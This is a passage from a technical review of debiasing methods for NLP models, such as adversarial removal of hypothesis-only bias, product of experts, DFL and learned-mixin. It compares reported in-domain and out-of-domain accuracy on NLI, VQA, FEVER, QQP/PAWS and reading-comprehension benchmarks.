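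For NLI, the main unlearning method is adversarial removal. Researchers train an encoder alongside a second classifier that predicts the label from the encoded hypothesis alone, and adjust the encoder to make this classifier fail. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues proposed two versions in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) and tested how well the resulting models transfer to other datasets. In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), they examined what bias remained in the encoder.

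### Training the encoder against a hypothesis-only classifier

Ordinary training maximises $p(y \mid P, H)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the premise $P$ and the hypothesis $H$. Belinkov and colleagues start from a different target, the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label. A model that ignores the premise cannot do well on this target. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P \mid y, H) = \log p(y \mid P, H) + \log p(P \mid H) - \log p(y \mid H).$$

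They treat the middle term as a constant, which assumes that premises and hypotheses are paired at random once the label is ignored. That is a strong assumption for SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise. Dropping the constant leaves the ordinary objective minus $\log p(y \mid H)$, which measures how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

To estimate that last term, they add a hypothesis-only classifier $q$ on top of the hypothesis encoder. With $\theta$ for the parameters of the encoders and the main classifier, and $\phi$ for those of the added classifier, training maximises two quantities at once:

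$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1(\theta) &= \log p_\theta(y \mid P, H) - \alpha \log q_{\phi,\theta}(y \mid H),\\
L_2(\phi) &= \beta \log q_{\phi,\theta}(y \mid H).
\end{aligned}
$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalises the encoder for making the label predictable from the hypothesis. The weight $\beta$ scales the updates to the added classifier.

In each training step, the encoder turns the hypothesis into a vector. The main classifier predicts the label from this vector and the premise's vector, while the added classifier predicts it from the hypothesis vector alone. The added classifier's error updates its own weights in the usual way, so it gets better at finding the cue. The gradient of that error also passes back to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer, which leaves its input unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. This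 updates the encoder to make the added classifier worse, while the main classifier's gradient updates it to improve on the full task. After training, researchers discard the added classifier.

The subtracted term affects training, unlike the $\log b_y$ in DRiFt's objective, because $q$ depends on an encoder that the main model also uses. Adversarial removal passes the bias-only gradient to the shared encoder with its sign reversed, whereas Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues stop that gradient from reaching a shared encoder.

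### Swapping in random premises

The second version needs no added classifier. Belinkov and colleagues replace the premise in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training pairs with one from another example and keep the original label. A random premise gives almost no information about that label, so a model that still predicts the label correctly is probably using the hypothesis alone. They reverse the gradient from these pairs before it reaches the hypothesis encoder and block it from the premise encoder.

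The justification is that averaging $p(y \mid P', H)$ over random premises $P'$ gives $p(y \mid H)$. In practice the method averages the logarithm of the probability instead. Because the logarithm is concave, the training objective is an upper bound on the intended one, so raising it does not guarantee that the intended objective rises. A reviewer of the companion paper pointed out a more practical problem. A neutral pair may well remain neutral with a new premise, in which case training penalises the model for a correct answer.

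### Results on SNLI and on other datasets

Belinkov and colleagues first tried both versions on artificial data. Each premise is the letter a or b, and it entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis starts with the same letter. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also ends with a c. An ordinary model learned to look only for the c and scored 50% on test data without it. With $\beta$ at 3.5 or higher, the version with the added classifier scored 100% on both the training and the test data, for every $\alpha$ they tried. Removing the bias did not reduce accuracy here, but the c has no meaning, so the model can discard it and keep all the information the task needs.

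For real data, they trained InferSent, an older network that encodes the two sentences separately, on SNLI. They tested it on twelve other test sets and chose the weights for each using that set's development data. The added classifier improved accuracy on nine of the twelve. Eight of those gains were below two points, and the largest was 6.5 points on SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in an event. Accuracy on SNLI fell by an average of 1.1 points, from a baseline of 84.2%.

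Most of the target datasets do not share SNLI's cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did worse than the majority baseline on every target dataset except MNLI, where it did about ten points better. This may explain why the gains on MNLI were small, at 1.4 and 1.7 points on its two development sets.

Random premises gave larger gains, but on only five of the twelve sets, and they lowered SNLI accuracy much more, by 11.2 points on average. On ADD-ONE-RTE, a dataset about inserting an adjective into a sentence, accuracy rose by 17.3 points, but the same model's SNLI accuracy fell by 49.6 points to 34.6%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about the same on SNLI, so the gain is unlikely to reflect better inference.

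The loss of in-domain accuracy also depended on the strength of the adversary. When Belinkov and colleagues raised the weights of the added classifier to between 1.5 and 5, the loss on SNLI grew to 1.8 points. The gain on SICK, another NLI dataset, rose from 1.8 to 11.0 points. On SciTail, which comes from science questions, a loss of 0.5 points became a gain of 2.7, but on JOCI, a dataset of common-sense inferences, a gain of 0.2 points became a loss of 2.2.

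Accuracy fell on SNLI-hard, which should have benefited most because cues in its hypotheses mislead. It dropped from 68.0% to 66.3% with the added classifier, and to 63.8% with stronger weights for that classifier. With random premises, it dropped to 55.6%.

The cue had not disappeared from the encoder either. In the companion paper, Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder after adversarial training and trained a fresh hypothesis-only classifier on its output. This classifier did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Even with a randomly weighted encoder, a classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for the majority baseline. One likely reason is that the pretrained word vectors carry the cue, and adversarial training did not update them. The encoder had apparently learned to defeat only the classifier used in adversarial training, which it can do by storing the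 cue in a form that this classifier does not detect. Heavy use of random premises lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy below the random-encoder result, but it also lowered accuracy on NLI.

### Using several adversaries at once

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tried to close this gap by training the encoder against up to 20 hypothesis-only classifiers at once. The encoder and the main classifier minimise

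$$(1 - \lambda)\, L_{\text{main}} - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i,$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the main model's cross-entropy loss, $L_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th adversary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The adversaries start from different random weights, so a form of the cue that one misses may be visible to another. To measure what remained, Stacey and colleagues froze the encoder, trained 20 fresh linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors, and reported the best accuracy (per cent).

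| Size of the hypothesis vector | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65 | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| 512 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 44 |
| 2,048 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

Larger vectors need more adversaries, presumably because they can store the cue in more forms. Belinkov and colleagues used a single adversary with 2,048-dimensional vectors, the setting in which removal worked worst.

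A single adversary could remove more of the cue when $\lambda$ was 0.9 or higher, but the main model's accuracy then dropped sharply. With 20 adversaries, accuracy did not drop even at the highest values of $\lambda$. In the final comparison, 20 adversaries raised accuracy from 83.3% to 84.1% on SNLI and from 65.7% to 67.4% on SNLI-hard. In a separate test with ten random seeds per condition, the gain on SNLI-hard was 1.6 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

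These results suggest that removing biased features need not lower in-domain accuracy, but the gain is small compared with the differences between papers. The debiased model's 67.4% on SNLI-hard is below the 68.0% that Belinkov and colleagues reported for their ordinary InferSent. Stacey and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points over 13 test sets, compared with 1.2 for PoE. Most of the 2.5-point gain comes from two sets, FN+ with 12.2 points and SPR with 13.5. Both have only two labels, and the ordinary model scored 38% and 30% on them, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Over the other eleven sets, the average gains are about 0.6 points for the 20 adversaries and 0.5 for PoE.

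Removal was also incomplete. Stacey and colleagues trained a 512-dimensional encoder against five linear adversaries, after which a new linear classifier reached only 44% accuracy. But a new non-linear classifier reached 66%, as high as a linear one on an encoder with no debiasing. Training against non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear classifier's accuracy only to 60%. The encoder is therefore guaranteed to hide the cue only from linear classifiers, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge.

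### Side effects in visual question answering

In-domain accuracy fell much more in VQA, where the added classifier predicts the answer from the question alone. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, applied gradient reversal to the question encoder of a strong VQA model. They trained on the two versions of VQA-CP and held out a tenth of the training data to measure in-domain accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

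| Dataset | Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | Ordinary | 65.8 | 37.9 |
| VQA-CP v1 | Adversarial | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Ordinary | 67.8 | 38.8 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Adversarial | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Adversarial, introduced gradually | 56.9 | 42.3 |

On the first version, the method raised out-of-domain accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered in-domain accuracy by 18.9. On the second, it lowered both scores until Grand and Belinkov changed the schedule. Because the reversed gradients had made training unstable, they left these gradients out for the first 2,000 steps and then increased them over the next 4,000. This helped on the second version but not on the first, where the ordinary model picks up the bias sooner. An earlier study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues found in-domain losses of only one to four points with the same technique, and Grand and Belinkov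 could not explain the difference. Like Clark and colleagues, Grand and Belinkov chose their settings using the test set, so their out-of-domain gains are probably somewhat overstated.

The overall gain on the first version combines a rise in accuracy on yes/no questions, from 42.6% to 77.6%, with a fall on questions with more varied answers, such as "What color is the", from 42.7% to 27.0%. Grand and Belinkov interpret the rise as a sign that the model had partly learned to answer yes/no questions without relying on typical answers. However, "no" is right for about 90% of the "Is there a" questions in the training set, and the test set reverses such patterns, so a model that had simply switched to "yes" would also score well.

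Errors on other questions show more directly what the model lost. Asked which animal was in a picture, the adversarial model answered "beach". It also failed on a question where the fact that mustard is usually yellow would have helped. A question's wording determines what kind of answer is possible, but the adversary penalises the encoder for keeping that information because it makes the answer easier to guess without the image. Grand and Belinkov suggest applying the penalty mainly to a question's first few words, where much of the bias lies.

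### Can a model lose the cue and keep the meaning?

The same problem could arise in NLI. He and colleagues argue that text features often mix useful meaning with superficial cues, so removing them completely could significantly hurt accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues similarly object that a hypothesis-only classifier may use some information that the full task requires, and they attribute the lower accuracy on SNLI-hard to removing that information.

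Removing a bias completely can also remove information the main classifier needs. Suppose that hypotheses with "not" are usually contradictions. If the hypothesis vector shows whether the sentence contains "not", a classifier can use the vector to predict the label better than chance. To keep every possible hypothesis-only classifier from beating chance, the encoder must therefore hide whether the hypothesis contains "not". The main classifier would then struggle to distinguish "The man is sleeping" from "The man is not sleeping", whatever the premise. With PoE, the main model can keep the negation in its representation and learn not to predict the label from it without comparing the two sentences.

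SNLI-hard offers a partial test of whether this happened. It contains the 33% of the SNLI test set that Gururangan and colleagues' classifier got wrong, so we can estimate each model's accuracy on the other 67%, where the cue points to the right label. A model that stops using the cue should lose accuracy there and gain on the hard examples. All the models below are versions of InferSent, and the last column is calculated from the other two (per cent).

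| Source | Training | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | Rest of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.0 | 92.2 |
| Belinkov and colleagues | Added classifier | 83.6 | 66.3 | 92.1 |
| Belinkov and colleagues | Random premises | 78.3 | 55.6 | 89.5 |
| Stacey and colleagues | Ordinary | 83.3 | 65.7 | 91.9 |
| Stacey and colleagues | 20 adversaries | 84.1 | 67.4 | 92.3 |
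| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | PoE | 80.4 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | DFL | 73.5 | 73.1 | 73.8 |

PoE and DFL produce the expected pattern, but they considerably reduce in-domain accuracy. The model trained with the added classifier doesn't follow that pattern. Almost all of its loss was on the hard examples, where it most needs to compare the two sentences, and it did as well as before on examples where the cue is enough. This is consistent with the objection that removing biased features damages useful information, but it doesn't show that erasing the cue caused the damage, since a fresh classifier could still recover most of the cue from the encoder.

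Belinkov and colleagues reply that SNLI-hard may still contain cues, as Gururangan and colleagues concede, in which case a model that ignores cues would lose accuracy there too. In the companion paper, they also argue that the lost information was mostly bias. They look at ten words strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, such as "sleeping" and "nobody". With one setting of the random-premise method, the model predicted contradiction 43% to 88% less often for hypotheses containing these words, but the other two settings in the comparison had no consistent effect. A model that had lost the meaning of "sleeping" might also predict contradiction less often, so this test cannot show whether the lost information was mostly bias.

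Stacey and colleagues have a stronger reply, because their method left less of the cue for linear classifiers to detect and still improved accuracy on SNLI-hard. They attribute the earlier losses to using too few adversaries. Yet their model also improved slightly on the rest of the test set, where losing the cue should have lowered accuracy. This looks more like a small general improvement than the loss of a shortcut. Stacey and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier work, where the gains could have come from the disturbance that adversarial training adds rather than from debiasing.

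The non-linear classifier's 66% also makes their result weaker evidence about the objection, which concerns complete removal. If the encoder still holds the cue in a less accessible form, it may hold the meaning as well. Of these NLI experiments, the random-premise method at its strongest settings came closest to real erasure, and its accuracy on the task fell heavily. That fall is only weak support for the objection, because the method also penalises correct answers on neutral pairs.

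## What accuracy did these methods report in and out of domain?

With BERT as the main model, the ensemble methods usually raised out-of-domain accuracy by two to eight points and lowered in-domain accuracy by less than two. With older and weaker main models, the in-domain losses were often much larger. Most of the evidence dates from 2019 and 2020. The table below gives results from Clark and colleagues (2019), Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2019), and Utama and colleagues (2020). Arrows run from the ordinary model's score to the debiased model's. A negative cost means that in-domain accuracy rose.

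| Tests | Method | Source | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | PoE | Clark and colleagues | 84.24 → 82.97 | 62.40 → 67.92 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| MNLI, HANS | PoE | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.51 → 84.19 | 61.88 → 66.31 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| MNLI, HANS | PoE | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 82.8 | 61.1 → 69.2 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| MNLI, HANS | Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.24 → 83.54 | 62.40 → 69.19 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
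| MNLI, HANS | DFL | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.51 → 83.95 | 61.88 → 69.26 | 0.6 | 7.4 |
| MNLI, HANS | Learned-mixin +H | Clark and colleagues | 84.24 → 83.97 | 62.40 → 66.15 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| MNLI, HANS | Learned-mixin +H | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 84.0 | 61.1 → 64.9 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | PoE | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.41 → 84.58 | 76.56 → 78.02 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
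| MNLI, MNLI-hard | PoE | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 83.5 | 76.8 → 79.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | DFL | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.41 → 83.72 | 76.56 → 77.37 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | Learned-mixin +H | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 → 80.5 | 76.8 → 79.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| SNLI, SNLI-hard | PoE | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 90.53 → 90.11 | 80.53 → 82.15 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| SNLI, SNLI-hard | DFL | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 90.53 → 89.57 | 80.53 → 83.01 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
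| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | PoE | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 85.99 → 86.46 | 56.49 → 66.25 | −0.5 | 9.8 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | PoE | Utama and colleagues | 85.8 → 83.3 | 57.9 → 61.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | DFL | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 85.99 → 83.07 | 56.49 → 64.02 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | Learned-mixin +H | Utama and colleagues | 85.8 → 83.1 | 57.9 → 60.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
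| QQP, PAWS | PoE | Utama and colleagues | 90.5 → 87.2 | 53.4 → 60.5 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| QQP, PAWS | Learned-mixin +H | Utama and colleagues | 90.5 → 84.7 | 53.4 → 60.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SQuAD, Adversarial SQuAD | PoE | Clark and colleagues | 80.61 → 78.63 | 42.54 → 47.17 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| SQuAD, Adversarial SQuAD | Learned-mixin +H | Clark and colleagues | 80.61 → 75.94 | 42.54 → 51.84 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | PoE | Clark and colleagues | 59.27 → 60.02 | 41.23 → 44.42 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
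| TriviaQA-CP, locations | Learned-mixin +H | Clark and colleagues | 59.27 → 57.74 | 41.23 → 47.77 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The main model is BERT except in the last four rows, where Clark and colleagues used versions of BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension network. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for SQuAD, which uses F1, and TriviaQA-CP, which uses exact match, the percentage of predicted answers identical to the correct one. For QQP and PAWS, Utama and colleagues report accuracy on each label separately, and the table shows the mean of the two. Utama and colleagues' learned-mixin is the +H version, which includes the entropy penalty, set to Clark and colleagues' default strength.

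### Word overlap

All three groups applied PoE to BERT with a bias-only model of word overlap. Accuracy rose by 4.4 to 8.1 points on HANS and fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points on MNLI, and larger gains came with larger losses. The gains are less certain than the losses. Utama and colleagues trained each model five times, and the standard deviation for PoE was 2.6 points on HANS but only 0.2 on MNLI. Clark and colleagues also saw high variance on HANS and suspect that the ensemble methods add to it.

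In their experiments, simple reweighting beat PoE with BERT on both tests. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, DFL, which generalises reweighting, also improved accuracy on HANS more than PoE did, but lost slightly more accuracy on MNLI. Despite the theoretical case for PoE, it therefore did not do better on HANS than these methods. Raising DFL's exponent from 2 to 3 increased accuracy on HANS by another 2.7 points, to 71.95%, but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 82.76%, tripling the in-domain drop from 0.6 points to 1.8. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the exponent of 3 using HANS, to make the comparison with Clark and colleagues' tuned method fair.

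In the same experiments, both methods lowered BERT's accuracy on one HANS label and raised it on the other, which an average over HANS doesn't show. Ordinary BERT was right on 98% of the entailment pairs and 25% of the non-entailment pairs. DFL with an exponent of 2 changed these figures to 90% and 49%, and PoE changed them to 96% and 37%. Both methods made BERT less likely to answer "entailment", but it still got more than half of the non-entailment pairs wrong.

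Learned-mixin without the entropy penalty left MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.29% and raised HANS accuracy by only 1.6 points. With the penalty, MNLI accuracy fell by 0.3 points and HANS accuracy rose by 3.8 in both papers that tested it. This is the closest agreement between papers in the table, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength with the help of HANS scores, and Utama and colleagues reused that setting.

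### How the loss depends on the two models

He and colleagues (2019) used DRiFt, which has the same loss as PoE, to debias three main models, pairing each with three bias-only models. The main models were BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, a small network that compares the words of the two sentences but ignores word order. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, followed by the F1 score for non-entailment on HANS, averaged over its three subsets.

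| Bias-only model | BERT | ESIM | Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5 / 6.7 | 78.1 / 3.5 | 72.2 / 0.4 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 84.3 / 48.1 | 75.0 / 18.7 | 68.6 / 5.2 |
| Sums of word vectors | 82.1 / 48.3 | 68.8 / 19.1 | 56.3 / 8.6 |
| Hand-crafted features | 81.7 / 57.7 | 68.9 / 35.8 | 58.8 / 40.1 |

In He and colleagues' DRiFt results, BERT lost at most 2.8 points on MNLI, while Decomposable Attention lost up to 15.9 and gained less on HANS in every case. The losses also depended on the bias-only model. With the hypothesis-only model, BERT lost 0.2 points on MNLI and 1.0 on SNLI, where it started at 90.8%. With the word-vector model, which uses both sentences, it lost 2.4 points on MNLI and 6.1 on SNLI. The largest loss was 25.7 points, when ESIM fell from 88.0% to 62.3% on SNLI with the word-vector model.

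Losing in-domain accuracy did not always make a model more robust to the cue in question. With Decomposable Attention, using the word-vector model lowered MNLI accuracy more than using the hand-crafted features did, but raised the HANS score by 8 points instead of 40. The hand-crafted features fit HANS better. A classifier that used them alone never recognised a non-entailment pair there, so it had learned exactly the rule that leads to errors on HANS.

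Deleting the examples that the bias-only model gets right was far worse. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 65.5% with the hypothesis-only model, 54.9% with word vectors and 51.7% with hand-crafted features. The two weaker networks dropped to about 27% with word vectors, below the majority baseline of 35.4%. On HANS, after deletion with the hand-crafted features, BERT had an F1 score of about 67 for non-entailment and 8 for entailment. A model that always answered "not entailed" would score 67 and 0, so BERT had largely switched from predicting entailment on HANS to predicting non-entailment.

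One of these results conflicts with later work. He et al.'s hypothesis-only model receives no premise and so cannot detect word overlap, yet debiasing BERT with it raised the non-entailment score on the first HANS subset from 7.8 to 79.8. When Karimi Mahabadi et al. also debiased BERT against hypothesis cues, using PoE, its accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.4%. He et al. used a full BERT as the bias-only model, while Karimi Mahabadi et al. used a small classifier. He et al. also trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs and the ordinary one for four, and they don't report the spread between runs, which is wide for HANS scores. Their gain with the hypothesis-only model may therefore be partly due to longer training or chance.

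The gains on HANS did not fully carry over to other tests. Two of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018 add an irrelevant phrase, such as "false is not true", to confuse models that rely on negation or word overlap. On the negation test, He and colleagues' ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 2.4 for entailment. Debiasing with hand-crafted features, which worked best on HANS, raised it only to 4.3, while debiasing with the word-vector model raised it to 17.9. On the overlap test, the hand-crafted features lowered the entailment F1 from 19.2 to 15.0. He and colleagues point out that the added phrases also make the sentences unlike anything in training, so a model may fail on them for reasons other than bias.

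### Cues in the hypothesis

The gains on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI were smaller than on HANS, between 0.8 and 3.0 points. Ordinary BERT already scored about 81% on SNLI-hard and 77% on MNLI-hard, which left less room for improvement.

PoE caused little loss of accuracy on MNLI. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the official matched test set, whose genres also occur in the training data, was 84.11% with and without PoE, while accuracy on its hard subset rose by 0.9 points. Utama and colleagues' results show how uncertain small losses are. Their PoE model lost 0.8 points on the development set, averaged over five runs. On the official test sets, where they could submit only one model, it lost 1.8 points on the matched set and gained 0.8 on the mismatched set, which has other genres.

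Learned-mixin +H did much worse, losing 3.8 points on MNLI and gaining 2.4 on the hard subset. With the same penalty, it had lost 0.3 points when the target was word overlap. Clark and colleagues had chosen that penalty for HANS. Utama and colleagues kept it for the hypothesis cue because they had no suitable development data for tuning, but it evidently suited that bias poorly.

The older InferSent network again lost more in-domain accuracy than BERT. On SNLI, it had lost 3.9 points with PoE and 10.7 with DFL. On matched MNLI, PoE lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.0% and raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.3 points, while DFL lowered it to 60.8% and raised hard-subset accuracy by 0.9 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried RUBi, the masking method from visual question answering. With BERT, RUBi did not lower in-domain accuracy on SNLI, MNLI or FEVER, but it gained only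 0.1 points on SNLI-hard, 0.6 on matched MNLI-hard and 1.1 on the symmetric FEVER pairs, and nothing on HANS.

Removing two biases at once did not reduce in-domain accuracy more than removing one. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a hypothesis-only model and a word-overlap model together. Joint PoE lowered accuracy on the mismatched MNLI development set from 84.5% to 84.4%, and raised it by 1.1 points on the hard subset and 6.2 on HANS. Joint DFL lowered mismatched accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the hard subset and 7.2 on HANS. These gains are close to each method's gains against a single bias, and joint PoE did better on HANS than PoE with the overlap model alone.

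Challenge sets target one known cue, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT models on SNLI and tested them on twelve other test sets. Neither method helped on the two MNLI sets, whose cues resemble SNLI's. On the other ten, both methods always beat ordinary training, by an average of 1.1 points for PoE and 1.2 for DFL. The largest gain was 3.8 points, for PoE on SciTail. The researchers tuned the strength of debiasing on each target's development data, so someone without labelled examples from the new domain should expect smaller gains.

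### Two different results for PoE on FEVER

Results in the table differ most between papers for PoE on FEVER. The two ordinary BERT models had similar accuracy, at 85.99% and 85.8% in domain and 56.49% and 57.9% on the symmetric pairs. PoE improved Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model on both tests. Utama and colleagues' model lost 2.5 points in domain and gained less than half as much as the other model on the symmetric pairs. The two debiased models differ by 3.2 points in domain, about ten times the standard deviation of 0.3 across Utama and colleagues' five runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

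The set-ups differ mainly in the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues trained theirs beforehand and kept it fixed. It takes the highest value in each dimension of a claim's word vectors and feeds the result to a small classifier. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues put a small classifier with three hidden layers on top of the main model and trained both together for three epochs. Their classifier presumably takes BERT's encoding of the claim as input, which is richer than pooled word vectors and changes as BERT trains.

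Joint training could explain why Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a smaller in-domain loss on FEVER than Utama and colleagues, but it doesn't fit their larger gain out of domain. An untrained bias-only model barely changes the main model's gradients at the start, so joint training should weaken the debiasing and shrink both the loss and the gain. The MNLI results fit this pattern. For each of the two biases, PoE lowered in-domain accuracy by about one point less for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and it also produced a smaller gain. On FEVER, however, their gain was more than twice as large. A difference in the quality of the bias-only models would fit both FEVER scores better. An overconfident bias-only model makes the main model overcorrect, which can lower its accuracy on both tests, and Xiong and colleagues found a claim-only model on FEVER to be poorly calibrated. Settling this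 conjecture would require running both bias-only models in the same code.

Joint training alone does not prevent the drop in in-domain accuracy. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used DFL with the same kind of bias-only model, accuracy on FEVER fell by 2.9 points.

Results for Schuster and colleagues' reweighting by telltale phrases show a similar discrepancy. In their own experiments, it lowered BERT's accuracy on FEVER by 1.6 points and raised it on the symmetric set by 3.3. When Utama and colleagues repeated it, the loss was 0.3 points and the gain 3.8. Their PoE had the same gain but about eight times the loss. A difference of one or two points in the reported loss on FEVER can evidently come from the implementation rather than the method. On a second version of the symmetric set, where ordinary BERT scored 64.4%, Utama and colleagues' gains were smaller: 2.1 points for this reweighting,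 1.1 for PoE and 0.5 for learned-mixin +H.

### Question pairs

On QQP, accuracy falls much more on one label than on average. The cue is word overlap, and the dataset calls paraphrases "duplicates". Utama and colleagues report these accuracies (per cent).

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
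| PoE | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

On QQP, PoE cut accuracy on duplicates by 7.6 points and learned-mixin +H cut it by 10.9, while accuracy on non-duplicates hardly changed. On PAWS, PoE gained 40.1 points on non-duplicates and lost 25.9 on duplicates. Much of the change therefore comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often, although the mean accuracy over the two labels still rose by 7.1 points.

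Overall accuracy on PAWS overstates the improvement. Because only 31% of the pairs are paraphrases, the PoE figures correspond to an overall accuracy of roughly 56%, up from 37%. A model that called every pair a non-duplicate would score 69%. On ordinary data, the debiased model would miss about 19% of duplicate questions, compared with 12% without debiasing.

### Reading comprehension

Clark and colleagues' results on SQuAD depend heavily on knowing the challenge set. The two SQuAD rows in the table use a bias-only model tailored to the distracting sentences by ignoring pronouns and numbers. With the general bias-only model, two methods lost more in domain than they gained on the harder of the two adversarial test sets: learned-mixin +H lost 6.5 points and gained 5.8, and PoE lost 2.4 and gained 1.9. Reweighting changed neither score by more than about a point with either bias-only model.

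Clark and colleagues single out TriviaQA-CP as the exception, with a small trade-off. Its training data has no location questions, so a model learns that the answer is rarely a place, and its challenge set contains only location questions. Their bias-only model receives only the labels that a tagger gives to names in the passage, such as "person" or "location". PoE improved both scores, by 0.8 points in domain and 3.2 on the location questions. Learned-mixin without the penalty had the best in-domain score, 61.64%, but gained nothing on location questions.

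With questions about people held out instead, PoE gained 0.9 points out of domain and lost less than 0.1 in domain. Learned-mixin +H gained 4.7 and lost 0.4. Clark and colleagues suggest that their main model does not reliably distinguish people's names from other names, such as those of organisations, and so never learned a strong bias against answering with people that debiasing could remove.

"Don't Take the Easy Way Out" reports its largest out-of-domain gain on VQA-CP, where Learned-mixin +H raised accuracy from 39.18% to 52.05%, compared with 39.93% for product of experts (PoE). It gives no in-domain score for that dataset, so the effect on in-domain accuracy is unknown.

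### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers often reuse earlier scores. *DBR* (2025) proposes another debiasing method and compares it with PoE using scores copied from an earlier paper. Its learned-mixin scores on MNLI and HANS match Clark and colleagues' after rounding, but it labels the MNLI scores as coming from the mismatched development set, while Clark and colleagues used the matched one. Its table therefore adds no independent evidence about how much in-domain accuracy is lost with PoE or learned-mixin.

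In a 2026 preprint, Mathew trained ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with 14 million parameters, as the main model for two epochs on all of SNLI, alongside a hypothesis-only model of the same kind. The main model's accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, or about 20 of the 9,824 test pairs, which is within sampling error. The two models gave the same answer on 45.00% of test pairs, down from 49.85%.

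Mathew's result is weak evidence that PoE now loses little in-domain accuracy. The method is called PoE but is a form of reweighting, and its bias-only model was unusually inaccurate. Mathew gives that model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. Only the lower figure is possible if all the percentages refer to the same test set, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% would both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of the pairs. An accuracy of 45.8% is well below the 61.8% that He and colleagues reached with BERT in 2019, so the debiasing had less to correct. The example weights that Mathew lists also differ by a factor of ten, though the stated formula allows a factor of about five at most.

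Mathew did not use any of the standard challenge sets either. On 150 SNLI test pairs with a negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The preprint also reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on purpose-built tests of negation, paraphrase, overlap and numbers. Its plot of accuracy against debiasing strength comes from a simulation, not from trained models.

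### When the loss was small

In the first table's 19 BERT comparisons from 2019 and 2020, the change in in-domain accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 5.8, and in 11 the loss was one point or less. He et al. reported losses of up to 6.1 points for BERT and 25.7 for ESIM.

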